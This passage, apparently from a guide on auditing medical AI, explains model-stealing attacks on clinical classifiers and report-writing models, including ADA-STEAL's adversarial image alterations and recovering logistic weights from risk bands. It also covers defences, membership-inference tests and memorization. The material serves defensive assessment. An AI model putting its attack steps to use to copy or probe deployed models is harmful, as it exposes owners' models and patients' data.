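The test set was small. The models' scores are consistent with 122 images, on which the gap between the copy and Radiologist A is about nine images. From sampling error alone, the 95 percent interval for the copy's accuracy is roughly 69 to 84 percent. The copy was also the best of 11 by test score, and selecting it that way biases its measured accuracy upward. The radiologists' scores come from an earlier paper and don't correspond to whole numbers of images out of 122, so the radiologists may have read a slightly different set.

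The copy also made different mistakes from the radiologists. It caught 90 percent of cancers, compared with 71 and 73 percent for the two radiologists, but it raised false alarms on 24 percent of images without cancer, compared with 13 and 19 percent. Radiologist A's accuracy is lower than both their sensitivity and specificity, which is impossible with only two categories. Accuracy therefore seems to cover three categories (normal, benign and malignant), so confusing normal with benign would count as an error, though it matters less than missing a cancer. In practice, a radiologist would also have the patient's history and the moving scan.

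How much the attacker gained from the queries matters more to the owner. The videos were labelled by whether they showed a malignancy, so an attacker could have trained on those labels without querying RadFormer. Raj and colleagues don't report how well that would have worked. Much the same team had published the videos and RadFormer's images, so an outsider might have to use data less similar to RadFormer's.

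The second target classified lung ultrasound images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy, and was 89.91 percent accurate. The copy trained with QueryWise was 63.87 percent accurate, slightly below the 65.97 percent achieved by ordinary training on random queries. Its agreement with the target was only slightly higher, at 71.22 percent against 70.59 percent. The copy recognised 33 percent of COVID-19 images, while the target recognised 83 percent. Labelling every image healthy would be correct for about 53 percent of the full dataset, so this copy had little clinical value.

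In the published reviews of Raj and colleagues' paper, one reviewer argued that 5,000 images is a lot for medical research. The researchers replied that attacks on everyday image classifiers often use millions of queries, and that unlabelled scans are easier to find than labelled ones. The objection and the reply are both fair. For rare diseases, finding enough suitable images may be the attacker's main obstacle.

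### Copying a model that writes radiology reports

Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* that an attacker may not need medical images to copy a medical model. They queried CheXagent, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes reports on chest X-rays, using everyday pictures from the public CIFAR-100 collection. CheXagent still writes radiology reports for these pictures, but the reports are short and repetitive and rarely mention disease, so a surrogate trained on them learns little about abnormal X-rays.

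Their method, ADA-STEAL, deals with this in three steps:

1. The attacker queries the target with ordinary pictures and trains a surrogate on the reports.
2. A separate language model, called the oracle, writes more varied descriptions of chest X-rays, most of them abnormal. The oracle was Zephyr-7B, a free general-purpose model that never sees the pictures.
3. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to make small changes to each picture, pushing the surrogate towards writing one of the oracle's reports. They then send the altered pictures to the target.

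The third step, adversarial domain alignment, alters the pictures so that the target responds to them more as if they were X-rays, though they still don't look like X-rays. The target described an enlarged heart and low lung volumes in an altered picture from the mushroom category. The surrogate trains on the target's new reports rather than the oracle's, so the oracle's medical errors matter less. Shen and colleagues started with 500 pictures, went through the steps three times and used 1,500 queries in total.

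The tests compared ADA-STEAL with Knockoff Nets, an earlier method that trains a copy on the target model's answers without altering the images. They used X-rays from two public collections, 3,858 from MIMIC-CXR and 590 from IU X-Ray. The main clinical measure was RadGraph, which checks whether a report contains the same findings, and relations between them, as a radiologist's.

| RadGraph score | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
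|---|---|---|
| CheXagent (the target) | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS, before copying | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS, Knockoff Nets | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS, ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent, Knockoff Nets | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Modified CheXagent, ADA-STEAL | 18.7 | 25.8 |

The results for IDEFICS, a general model for images and text, are more informative than those for the modified CheXagent. With ADA-STEAL, IDEFICS reached about 75 percent of the target's score on both collections. ADA-STEAL also beat Knockoff Nets on the two other measures, which compare wording and meaning. The modified CheXagent reached 99 percent of the target's score on IU X-Ray, but it was the target's own model with a general language model in place of the medically trained one. It therefore apparently kept the target's image-reading parts, which an outside attacker wouldn't have.

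The target's scores were low, so a copy with similar scores may not be safe to use. Shen and colleagues also measured similarity to radiologists' reports rather than to the target's, so they tested accuracy more than agreement with the target. With a weaker target, Med-Flamingo, the copy's RadGraph score was only 1.2, against the target's 2.7. Even so, the experiment shows that a shortage of public X-rays is not a reliable defence.

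### Testing one's own product

An owner can run the same attack on their own model. They should send as many queries as one customer could in a month, use only images an outsider could obtain, and try at least two surrogate designs. They should then test the copy on images from the product's real patients, because results on an attacker's own test data can be misleading.

Testers should compare the copy with a model that always gives the most common answer, and with a surrogate trained without any queries on whatever labelled public data already exists. The copy's advantage over this surrogate measures what the owner could lose through the interface. If there is no advantage, the queries reveal little that a competitor couldn't get elsewhere. If the service also returns heat maps or other explanations, the test should include them, because they can make copying easier.

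### Returning less detail

The simplest defence is to return less information, such as a label without its score. This works best against equation-solving and less well against surrogate training, since QueryWise needed only labels. But without the scores, a radiologist can't tell a borderline case from a near-certain one, read the most suspicious images first, or apply a lower threshold to a patient for whom a missed infection would be especially dangerous. The hospital also loses a safety check, because it can't test whether about 70 percent of patients with a score of 0.7 have the disease.

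Rounding probabilities to whole percentages makes almost no difference to clinicians, but it barely protects a logistic score, as the worked example shows. Risk bands such as low, medium and high keep some of the clinical value, but an attacker who knows the cut-offs can still recover the weights. Suppose the bands in the example change at probabilities of 0.269 and 0.5. With the first feature at 0, the attacker sees the band change when the second feature reaches 0.5 and again when it reaches 1. That gives two equations, b + 0.5 × w2 = −1 and b + w2 = 0, so b = −2 and w2 = 2. The attacker can find w1 in the same way.

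Hiding detail in the output of a logistic score mostly just increases the number of queries needed to copy it. An owner who can't accept that the formula may be copied should rely on contracts and patents, or compete on something other than secrecy. For an image classifier, a reasonable compromise is to show scores to clinicians in the hospital's viewer but return only labels through the bulk interface.

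Services can also reject incomplete inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that omitting features made some attacks much more efficient by isolating the effect of one feature at a time. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of training, does not defend against copying. As Tramèr and colleagues note, a model whose weights are all set to zero, regardless of the training data, is perfectly private, yet an attacker can easily recover those weights.

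### Limiting, checking and watching users

A query limit has to be lower than the number of queries an attack needs but high enough for honest customers. For medical images, an attack may need no more queries than an honest customer does. At 1,000 images a day, the invented company would allow QueryWise's 5,000 queries in five days and ADA-STEAL's 1,500 in two. With a limit of 100 a day, QueryWise would take 50 days, but the limit might be too low for a busy hospital. An attacker with several accounts could go faster. Limits are more useful against exact recovery of neural networks, which takes hundreds of thousands of queries. They are useless for protecting a risk score that can be copied with a dozen.

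Verifying users makes extra accounts harder to open and gives the model's owner someone to sue. Verification works only if it establishes who is using the account. Checking only that a licence number exists wouldn't stop the kind of impersonation that OpenEvidence alleged. Verification also doesn't stop a genuine customer from copying the model, so the contract should forbid using its answers to train other models.

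Monitoring means looking for patterns of queries that suggest copying. Each attack would leave different signs:

- Equation-solving and exact recovery use unnatural inputs, such as patients who differ in only one feature or long series of nearly identical images.
- ADA-STEAL sends pictures that aren't X-rays. A simple filter that rejects non-medical images might stop it.
- QueryWise sends real ultrasound frames, which look like ordinary use. The best clues may be the volume and the many frames from the same few patients.

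This list is inferred from how the attacks work. Neither QueryWise nor ADA-STEAL was tested against a monitor that could block an account, so these experiments don't show how well one would work. False alarms are likely, since a hospital with an unusual scanner or a research project might look like an attacker. The first response to an alert should be a phone call to the customer, not an automatic cut-off that interrupts patient care.

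### Altering the answers

Some defences change the model's answers to spoil the attacker's training data. Raj and colleagues tested three on a simplified version of RadFormer. Maximum Angular Deviation and Gradient Redirection adjust the output probabilities to push a surrogate's training in the wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers to inputs that look unlike the original training data. The figures show accuracy in percent.

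| | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.34 | 80.32 | 88.52 | 86.88 |
| Copy, random queries | 75.40 | 78.68 | 62.29 | 69.67 |
| Copy, queries chosen for uncertainty | 74.59 | 64.75 | 65.57 | 75.40 |
| Copy, queries chosen for variety | 70.49 | 72.13 | 72.95 | 79.50 |

No defence worked against all three attacks. In five of the nine combinations of attack and defence, the copy was more accurate with the defence than without it, though some of these differences come from only one or two images. Every defence also reduced the original model's accuracy, with Maximum Angular Deviation reducing it by nine percentage points.

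One of the paper's reviewers objected that some of the defences did reduce the copies' accuracy, so the results didn't justify dismissing them. The objection seems reasonable for Adaptive Misinformation, which lowered the accuracy of two of the copies by 9 and 13 points and that of the owner's model by less than one. Raj and colleagues tested the defences only against three older attacks, so their effect on QueryWise, the stronger method, is unknown.

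Even a defence that worked would be hard to justify in medicine. Adaptive Misinformation deliberately gives wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, which could come from a patient with unusual anatomy or a clinic with an old machine. An average loss of one percentage point in accuracy could fall mainly on such patients. Shen and colleagues didn't test any defences, but they note that existing ones add noise to a classifier's scores and don't suit report-writing models, whose reports have to stay accurate.

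### Proving a theft afterwards

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner show that a suspicious product is a copy, but they don't prevent copying. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes two main kinds of watermark. An owner can hide a string of bits in the model's parameters, but then needs the suspect's model file to check for it. Or the owner can train the model to give unusual answers to secret trigger inputs, and later send those inputs to the suspect's service to see if it gives the same answers.

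Matching answers to triggers can be evidence that a model was copied. If a model has three possible answers and the owner uses 30 triggers, an unrelated model answering at random would match about 10. The chance of it matching 20 or more would be about 1 in 5,000. Unrelated models don't answer at random, so the owner should also try the triggers on several independently trained models to see how often they match.

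Each trigger is an input that a medical model is deliberately trained to answer wrongly, so the owner should use inputs that could never come from a patient, such as an X-ray with an artificial pattern across it, and tell the regulator about them. The owner can also give each customer a version with different triggers. If a stolen file turns up, the owner can use the triggers to identify which customer's version it was.

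The main weakness is that a surrogate may not inherit the watermark. Copying the model file copies the watermark too, but an attacker who trains a surrogate on the model's answers will probably never send a trigger, so the surrogate would not be trained on the unusual response. Boenisch warns that a watermark may not carry over fully to a surrogate, even if the attacker does not try to remove it. For a report-writing model, the owner could put a statistical pattern in the wording of its reports, which a surrogate might learn. But Wang and Luan explain that paraphrasing can weaken such patterns, and an attacker could paraphrase the reports before training on them.

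To fingerprint a model, the owner looks for distinctive behaviour it already has, such as unusual mistakes, and checks whether the suspect model shares it. This suits medicine better than planting wrong answers. However, Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates reproduce a target's mistakes less well than its correct answers, and the gallbladder copies disagreed with the original on at least a fifth of images. A rough copy may therefore share too few mistakes to prove anything. Query logs may then be better evidence, especially if one account sent thousands of images shortly before a competing product appeared.

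## Testing whether a model's answers reveal who was in its training data

A model tends to give more confident answers about records it trained on than about similar records it did not. Membership inference uses this difference to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. The attacker needs the record and, for the methods below, black-box access with scores. Testing one person takes between one and about 20 queries, so the query limits that slow down copying do little to prevent this attack.

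### Why training affects confidence

Training lowers the loss by raising the score the model gives to each training record's correct answer. Some of the improvement comes from general patterns, such as what pneumonia usually looks like, and carries over to new patients, but some comes from details of individual records and doesn't. A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new ones.

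A model can be much less confident on new data than on its training data even when its accuracy is only slightly lower. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of everyday pictures. Their basic classifier was right on 99.9 percent of its training pictures and 93.6 percent of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new ones.

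The simplest attack labels a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this on a CIFAR-10 model, using a set of pictures of which half were members. The attack was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

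Inferring from a confident answer that a record was in the training data is unreliable, because some records are easy to classify. A clear X-ray of healthy lungs would get a confident answer whether or not the model had trained on it. To interpret a confidence score, the attacker needs to know what score the record would have received if the model had not trained on it.

### The shadow-model test

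Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, dealt with this by training imitations of the target, called shadow models. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data.
2. They train several shadow models, each on some of these records, and note which records each one used.
3. They run both used and unused records through the shadow models, and train a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart by their scores.
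4. They query the target with the person's record and pass its scores to this classifier, which answers "in" or "out".

A membership inference attack on a model built from Texas hospital discharge records was over 70 percent accurate, but most of its errors were records wrongly identified as training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) calculate in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that it flagged 86 percent of the records that were in the training data and about 39 percent of those that weren't. An attacker could therefore tell little about whether any one patient's record had been used.

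### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues improved on this by making a separate comparison for each record. Their test calculates a ratio:

Λ = p(s | record in training data) / p(s | record not in training data)

Here s is the target's score for the record, and each p measures how common such a score is among models of that kind. A ratio of 20 means that the score is 20 times more typical of models that trained on the record. The test works as follows:

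1. The attacker trains many reference models (another name for shadow models) on samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the record and half don't.
2. They take each model's probability p for the record's correct answer and convert it to s = log(p/(1 − p)), the same conversion that reverses a logistic risk score. The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. They calculate the mean and spread of the scores in each half, which gives two bell curves.
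4. They query the target, convert its answer in the same way, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.
5. They flag the record if the ratio is above a threshold, which they set high enough to keep false positives rare.

In this invented example, the target gives the correct answer a probability of 92 percent for two X-rays, so s is about 2.5 for both. Every curve has a spread (standard deviation) of 1.

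| | Unusual X-ray | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of models trained with it | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |
| Mean score of models trained without it | 0 (50%) | 2.5 (92%) |
| Ratio at a score of 2.5 | 20 | 0.9 |

The same answer is strong evidence that the unusual X-ray was in the training data, but almost no evidence that the typical one was. Before querying the target model, the attacker can also tell from the distance between the two curves which people they can test reliably.

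Carlini and colleagues compared a likelihood-ratio test with a simple loss cut-off on CIFAR-10. When each method could wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of non-members, the likelihood-ratio test found 8.4 percent of members and the loss cut-off found none. Yet their average accuracies were fairly close, at 63.8 and 59.4 percent.

The attack needs a lot of computing but not much inside knowledge. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models, each of which took about six minutes to train, and found little benefit from using more than 64. The attack worked just as well when the reference models shared no training records with the target, as long as the data came from the same source, but less well when the data came from a different source. Guessing the wrong architecture for the target made only a small difference if the attacker chose a similar one.

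An "offline" version of the attack needs less computation. It trains models only on data that excludes the record, then checks whether the target model's score for that record is unusually high compared with theirs. The attacker can train these models in advance and use them to test any record later. At the same false positive rate, the offline version found at most 20 percent fewer members of the training data than the full version.

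Both versions need scores. Other attacks use only labels, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether those can identify anyone with confidence. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, white-box access adds little to the test itself because a record's loss is already the best single clue to membership. But an attacker with the model file can calculate scores that the product doesn't display.

### Two calculations for reading a result

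An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it exposes a few patients completely. Suppose an attack is always right about whether 10 of 1,000 patients were in the training data and guesses at random about the other 990. It gets 10 + 495 = 505 right, so its average accuracy is 50.5 percent. An attack that is right 50.5 percent of the time about every patient has the same average, but it is practically useless and exposes nobody.

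Researchers usually report an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to EU data protection law, where the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out.

Even an attack with a low false positive rate can wrongly flag many people when few of those tested are members of the training data. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and 1 percent of the people tested are members. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 are members, and the attack flags 100 of them. It also flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members. A flagged person therefore has about a 50 percent chance (100/199) of being a member.

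The general formula is π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR). TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and π is the prior, meaning the probability of membership before the test. The same attack gives very different results with different priors:

| Prior | Members flagged per 100,000 people | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
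| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |

Many experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the bottom row. A real attacker's prior depends on what they already know. It may be far below 1 percent for a random person, but quite high for someone with a rare disease who was treated at the hospital that built the model.

### The 2026 audit of individual patients

Earlier tests of medical models did no better than chance, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, but they measured only the average risk across all patients. The *Nature* study by Moritz Knolle and his colleagues measured each patient's risk separately.

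The seven medical datasets included images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and electronic health records. One dataset contained 21,799 ECGs and another 377,110 chest X-rays. Knolle told Physics World that he compared the probability the target model gave a record with the probability his own model gave it, having not been trained on that record. This method resembles the offline version of the likelihood-ratio test.

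TUM reported that the attacks identified some patients in the training data almost perfectly. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, said this happened even where the average results suggested that the model was safe. A high success rate in an experiment doesn't guarantee the same certainty in a real attack, which also depends on how likely it was beforehand that the patient was in the training data. None of these accounts gives the number of patients exposed in this way or the number of non-members wrongly flagged. Anyone comparing their own model with these results would need both figures, which the *Nature* article may give.

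Patients from underrepresented groups were at greater risk of being identified as part of the training data, including those with uncommon diseases, those from demographic minorities and those whose data had been collected in an unusual way. Knolle found that minority patients tended to be overrepresented among the 1 percent of patients at highest risk.

An earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests why. They added 1,000 unusual pictures to 50,000 ordinary ones and found that the unusual ones were easier to detect as training data. When a model has few similar records to learn from, it can score an unusual record well only by learning that record's details. In medicine, the patients who are easiest to identify may therefore also have the rarest and most sensitive conditions.

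The number of patients at high risk also rose as the models became larger and more complex. Carlini and colleagues had seen the same trend with everyday pictures. A developer who replaces a model with a larger one should therefore repeat the test, even if the training data hasn't changed.

The attacker must already have the patient's record, access to the target model, and other models trained on the same type of data. A clinician can easily get the record and access to the model, but can usually read the diagnosis in the chart anyway.

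### The argument that membership is a weak threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue in their critical review that membership inference is rarely a real danger. In their view, an attack matters only if it reliably reveals something new and sensitive without excessive resources, and works against a model that someone would actually deploy, meaning one that is accurate and doesn't badly overfit.

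A review of 13 well-known attacks, tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, found that none met all of the review's conditions. Many of the targets were poor models. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, only seven had a target that was both accurate and not badly overfitted. Only 16 of the 61 combinations were reliable, meaning that at least 95 percent of the records flagged as members were members, assuming that 10 percent of all tested records were.

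The review's main argument is that an attack can disclose a private fact with certainty only when the patient's membership in the training data was already obvious. If the dataset covers a whole population, everyone already knows who is in it, so testing for membership reveals nothing. If it covers only part of the population, the record the attacker holds might also fit someone else, so the patient can plausibly deny being in it.

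Jebreel and Sánchez, from the same research group, repeated the likelihood-ratio test on better-trained models, and their results support the point about reliability. One version used standard techniques against overfitting, such as varying the training images. Another used those techniques and started from a model already trained on a large general collection. The figures below are percentages.

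| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new pictures | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Chance that a flagged picture is a member, at a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 93.6 | 10.3 | 95 |
| With techniques against overfitting | 94.1 | 2.7 | 67 |
| Also starting from an existing model | 97.0 | 0.5 | 49 |

The last column uses a much stricter threshold, targeting a false positive rate of 0.001 percent. It also assumes the attacker must set the threshold using their reference models, as a real attacker would. Better training made the model more accurate and harder to attack.

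The flagged pictures also changed from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random starting points. The attack flagged 4,833 pictures at least once, but only 367 of them in all 12 runs.

These are strong reasons not to treat a flag as proof. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the risk to patients:

- The denial argument works for records with a few common details, such as age and postcode. It works less well for a chest X-ray or a full set of blood results, which will rarely match two people exactly.
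- Certainty is a high standard. An insurer or employer might act on a strong suspicion, and the review accepts that uncertain results can provide leads for further investigation.
- The review rates an attack as expensive if it requires training two or more extra models. That is a real obstacle for a huge model, but many clinical models are small and cheap to train.
- Neither the review nor the experiments tested a modern clinical model. The experiments used pictures, traffic signs and shopping records. The review predates the publication of the Knolle audit.

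Training a model again can change which patients it exposes, but this doesn't protect the patients exposed by the version a hospital releases.

### A general hospital cohort and a cancer-only cohort

The two positions are easier to compare on specific datasets. Suppose an attacker has someone's routine blood test and wants to know whether that person has cancer. About 5 percent of the people the attacker might target have it. The attack is the one in the worked example with a 1 percent prior, so a flagged person has about a 50 percent chance of being in the training data.

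The first model was trained on patients from a general hospital, about 5 percent of whom have cancer. Even if an attacker learns with certainty that someone was in the training data, the chance that the person has cancer is still about 5 percent, so the review's argument holds for this model.

The other model predicts how well patients will respond to a cancer treatment, so everyone in its training data has cancer. Before the attack, the chance that the person has cancer is about 5 percent. If the attack flags them as a member, there is a 50 percent chance that they are one and therefore have cancer, and a 50 percent chance that they are a non-member, about 4 percent of whom have cancer in this example. Together, these give about a 52 percent chance that the person has cancer. They could still deny having cancer, but the attacker's estimate has risen about tenfold. For a patient whose membership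 the attack identifies almost perfectly, the estimate would be close to 100 percent.

Researchers on both sides accept that what membership reveals depends on whom the training data came from. Ben Glocker of Imperial, who worked on the audit, told Ntumba that membership may reveal little if the data came from a broad population. According to the review, membership can violate privacy if the dataset comes from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction programme. The two sides disagree mainly about how reliable an attack must be to count as a threat. For a cancer-only model, the audit's argument about a few highly exposed patients is more convincing than the review's standard of near-certainty.

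Many datasets fall in between. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained mainly on recordings from the Montreal Heart Institute, a specialist hospital. Membership in such a dataset would suggest that someone had been a heart patient, but wouldn't reveal which condition they had. Membership in a general hospital's dataset can reveal where someone received care, which may matter if they were hiding it from an abusive partner.

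The privacy risk depends as much on what the attacker already knows as on the cohort. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself, but becomes much more worrying when the attacker needs only a little information about the person to do it. An attacker who has already stolen a patient's letter from a cancer specialist learns almost nothing more by confirming that the patient was in the training data.

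The likelihood-ratio test also needs the record's correct label. If the label is the diagnosis, an attacker who knows it has nothing left to learn. An attacker who doesn't know it could try every possible label, but each extra try adds another chance of a false match. The same limitation applies to attacks on the cancer-treatment model, because its label is how the patient responded to treatment. An assessor should therefore test what an attacker could do both with and without the label.

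### Using AI agents to run the test

Membership tests take programming and statistical skill that many hospitals lack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could run them. The agents audited six small clinical models, three that classified breast tumours and three that predicted deaths in intensive care. Each audit included a shadow-model membership test and three other tests, which covered calibration and resistance to altered inputs.

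Eniolade ran each agent three times on each model, for 54 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent's scores were close to reference values hidden from the agent.

| Agent | Complete runs | Cost of all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Five of GPT-4o's seven failed runs ended without a results file. In another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it combined correct results into a wrong total.

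At this low cost, price no longer seems a good excuse for skipping a simple audit. But the experiment shows only that agents can follow detailed instructions. Eniolade gave them a step-by-step description of each attack, including how many shadow models to train, so they didn't have to decide what to test. He is the study's only author, and the scoring system comes from another of his papers, which had not been peer reviewed. The runs took place in June 2026, and newer models have since replaced all three agents, so GPT-4o's failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

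The audit's design is a bigger problem than the agents' performance. Its membership score uses only the attack's average accuracy, measured on at most 200 members and 200 non-members. In the reference results, the attack was right no more than about 52 percent of the time, so every model got an excellent score. As the first worked example showed, several patients could still be fully exposed despite such a result.

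The overall score shows even less about membership risk, because membership counts for only a quarter of it. The best model scored 90 out of 100 and earned the top rating. If the membership attack had been right every time, that model would still have scored about 66, enough for conditional approval. A hospital that uses an agent should give it a better specification, report the membership results separately, and check whether the agent's commands could send patient data to an outside provider.

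### How to set up and read a membership test

A model's owner can run a stronger test than most attackers because the owner knows who was in the training data. The test is similar for clinical language models, such as the one tested in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), except that the scores come from text.

Membership is better tested per patient than per file. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tested whether a single image slice had been in the training data, not whether any of the patient's images had. The Montreal dataset has more than five ECGs per patient on average, so an attacker with several of someone's recordings could combine the evidence from them. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues kept all of each patient's recordings in the same part of the dataset. This is good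 practice for a membership test too, because the patients held back from training can serve as non-members.

**The non-members should be comparable to the members.** If the members' X-rays come from an old scanner and the non-members' from a new one, the test may detect the scanner instead of membership. To check, the tester can train a simple classifier to separate the two groups using only the inputs. If it succeeds, the groups aren't comparable.

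Measuring a low false positive rate requires many non-members, meaning patients whose records weren't in the training data. With 200 non-members, one false positive is a rate of 0.5 percent, so the test can't measure a rate of 0.1 percent. If the attack flags none of 3,000 non-members, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. A small hospital may not have that many suitable patients, in which case it should say that it can't rule out a higher rate.

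The tester should train at least 64 reference models, with each patient in the training data of half of them. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer models, estimating one spread for all records worked better than estimating a separate spread for each. The tester should set the threshold using the reference models or a separate set of patients, and then keep it fixed. Setting it on the final test results makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in practice.

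A patient's privacy risk depends on the other records in the training data, so it is best measured for the model that will be released. A patient with a rare disease may stand out in one dataset but be one of twenty similar patients in another. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of measuring each record's risk. The usual method averages over models trained on different samples of data. The paper's alternative keeps the real training data, replaces only the record being tested, and retrains from different random starting points. The usual method misclassified 94 percent of high-risk records as low-risk for one program that generates synthetic census records, and 40 percent for a CIFAR-10 image classifier.

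Retraining for every patient would take a lot of computation, so a tester could first rank all patients with the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, then apply the method of Guépin and colleagues to those near the top. Jebreel and Sánchez found that rankings were more stable between runs than lists of flagged records. The tester should still check a fairly wide group, because the order at the very top changes between runs.

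The results should include the true positive rate at several low false positive rates, the chance that a flagged person was in the training data at several realistic priors, and the distribution of risk across individual patients. They should also show which groups are overrepresented among the patients at highest risk.

Suppose a developer tests an attack on a model trained on 1,000 cancer patients and reports that the attack's average accuracy is 50.5 percent. A buyer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model is safe. But if the attack also has a true positive rate of 1 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it correctly flags 10 of the patients, while guessing at the same false positive rate would flag about one.

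The interpretation depends on the prior and on how far those 10 patients stand out. At a prior of 1 percent, only about 9 percent of flagged people would be members, so an attacker testing strangers would learn little. But the tester should still raise the threshold. If the false positives disappear and the 10 patients are still flagged, the model exposes those patients, and the developer should consider restricting access or retraining with a defence such as differential privacy. If the patients are no longer flagged either, the evidence that the model exposes them is much weaker.

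## Testing whether generative models reveal patient data or hidden instructions

A generative model, which writes text or continues a medical record, can reveal more than membership. It can output facts about a patient that the attacker didn't know. The facts may come from the model's training data, or from records that the software fetches while someone is using it. A chatbot can also repeat its system prompt. (Image generators can reproduce training scans, which the section on model files covers.)

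### Why models repeat some training text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the training text. Savine (2024) points out in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorization in medical language models, that the best solution in theory is to memorize the next token after every passage. In practice, a model with a huge and varied training set mostly learns general patterns.

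After "the patient denies chest", almost any medical model will predict "pain" from general patterns. But nothing in medicine predicts a particular patient's phone number, so a model can lower its loss on that number only by storing it. In their review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) report that models memorize rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, even without overfitting. This puts patients with rare diseases at particular risk, as membership inference does.

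Repetition adds to the risk, and clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. If a sentence about someone's HIV treatment appears in 12 notes and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on that sentence 36 times instead of three. The most exposed text is therefore text that recurs in one patient's notes but rarely appears in other patients' notes.

A developer can measure this by planting a made-up secret in the training data. After training, they rank every possible secret of the same format by the probability the model gives it, and calculate:

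exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the planted secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the planted code first, its exposure is about 13.3. If the model ranks it 5,000th, its exposure is 1, a typical result for a model that never trained on the code. The developer can also plant one code once and another ten times to see how much repetition affects exposure.

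### Telling memorization from clinical inference

A model can guess correctly about a patient without leaking training data. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, in whom a model should suspect tuberculosis. But the model should not predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

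The cleanest way to separate memorization from inference is to compare models trained with and without the patient's record, much as the likelihood-ratio test does for membership. Savine's formula for this "counterfactual memorization" is the average performance on a record by models trained on it, minus the average performance by models that weren't. Suppose models trained with a patient's record predict HIV for that patient in 40 percent of runs. The prediction is almost entirely inference if models trained without the record do so in 38 percent of runs, and almost entirely memorization if they do so in 3 percent.

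Most developers can't afford to retrain a large model many times. They can instead compare the model with its version from before medical training, or compare patients in the training data with similar patients who aren't in it.

A Yale experiment shows why a comparison is necessary. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3, a general language model, on the records of 10,000 hospital inpatients so that it could suggest diagnoses. They then gave the model the start of each training record and checked whether it continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original.

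| Length of the start supplied | Before training on the records | After training on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

With the longer start, the model matched the original in 7.2 percent of cases before training on any of these records. Clinical notes are full of standard phrases, and a long extract gives a model plenty of text to copy. A tester who reported only the 28.2 percent would overstate memorization by about a third.

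### Six tests of a health-record model

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests for models that read and generate sequences of medical codes, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, instead of sentences. They tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which they trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records.

| Test | What the tester does | What the tester needs to see | Result |
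|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Compares generated codes with the patient's real record | Generated codes | Longer prompts gave closer matches, mostly on routine laboratory tests |
| T2 | Checks for a sensitive diagnosis that the prompt left out | Generated codes | Nobody flagged from demographics alone |
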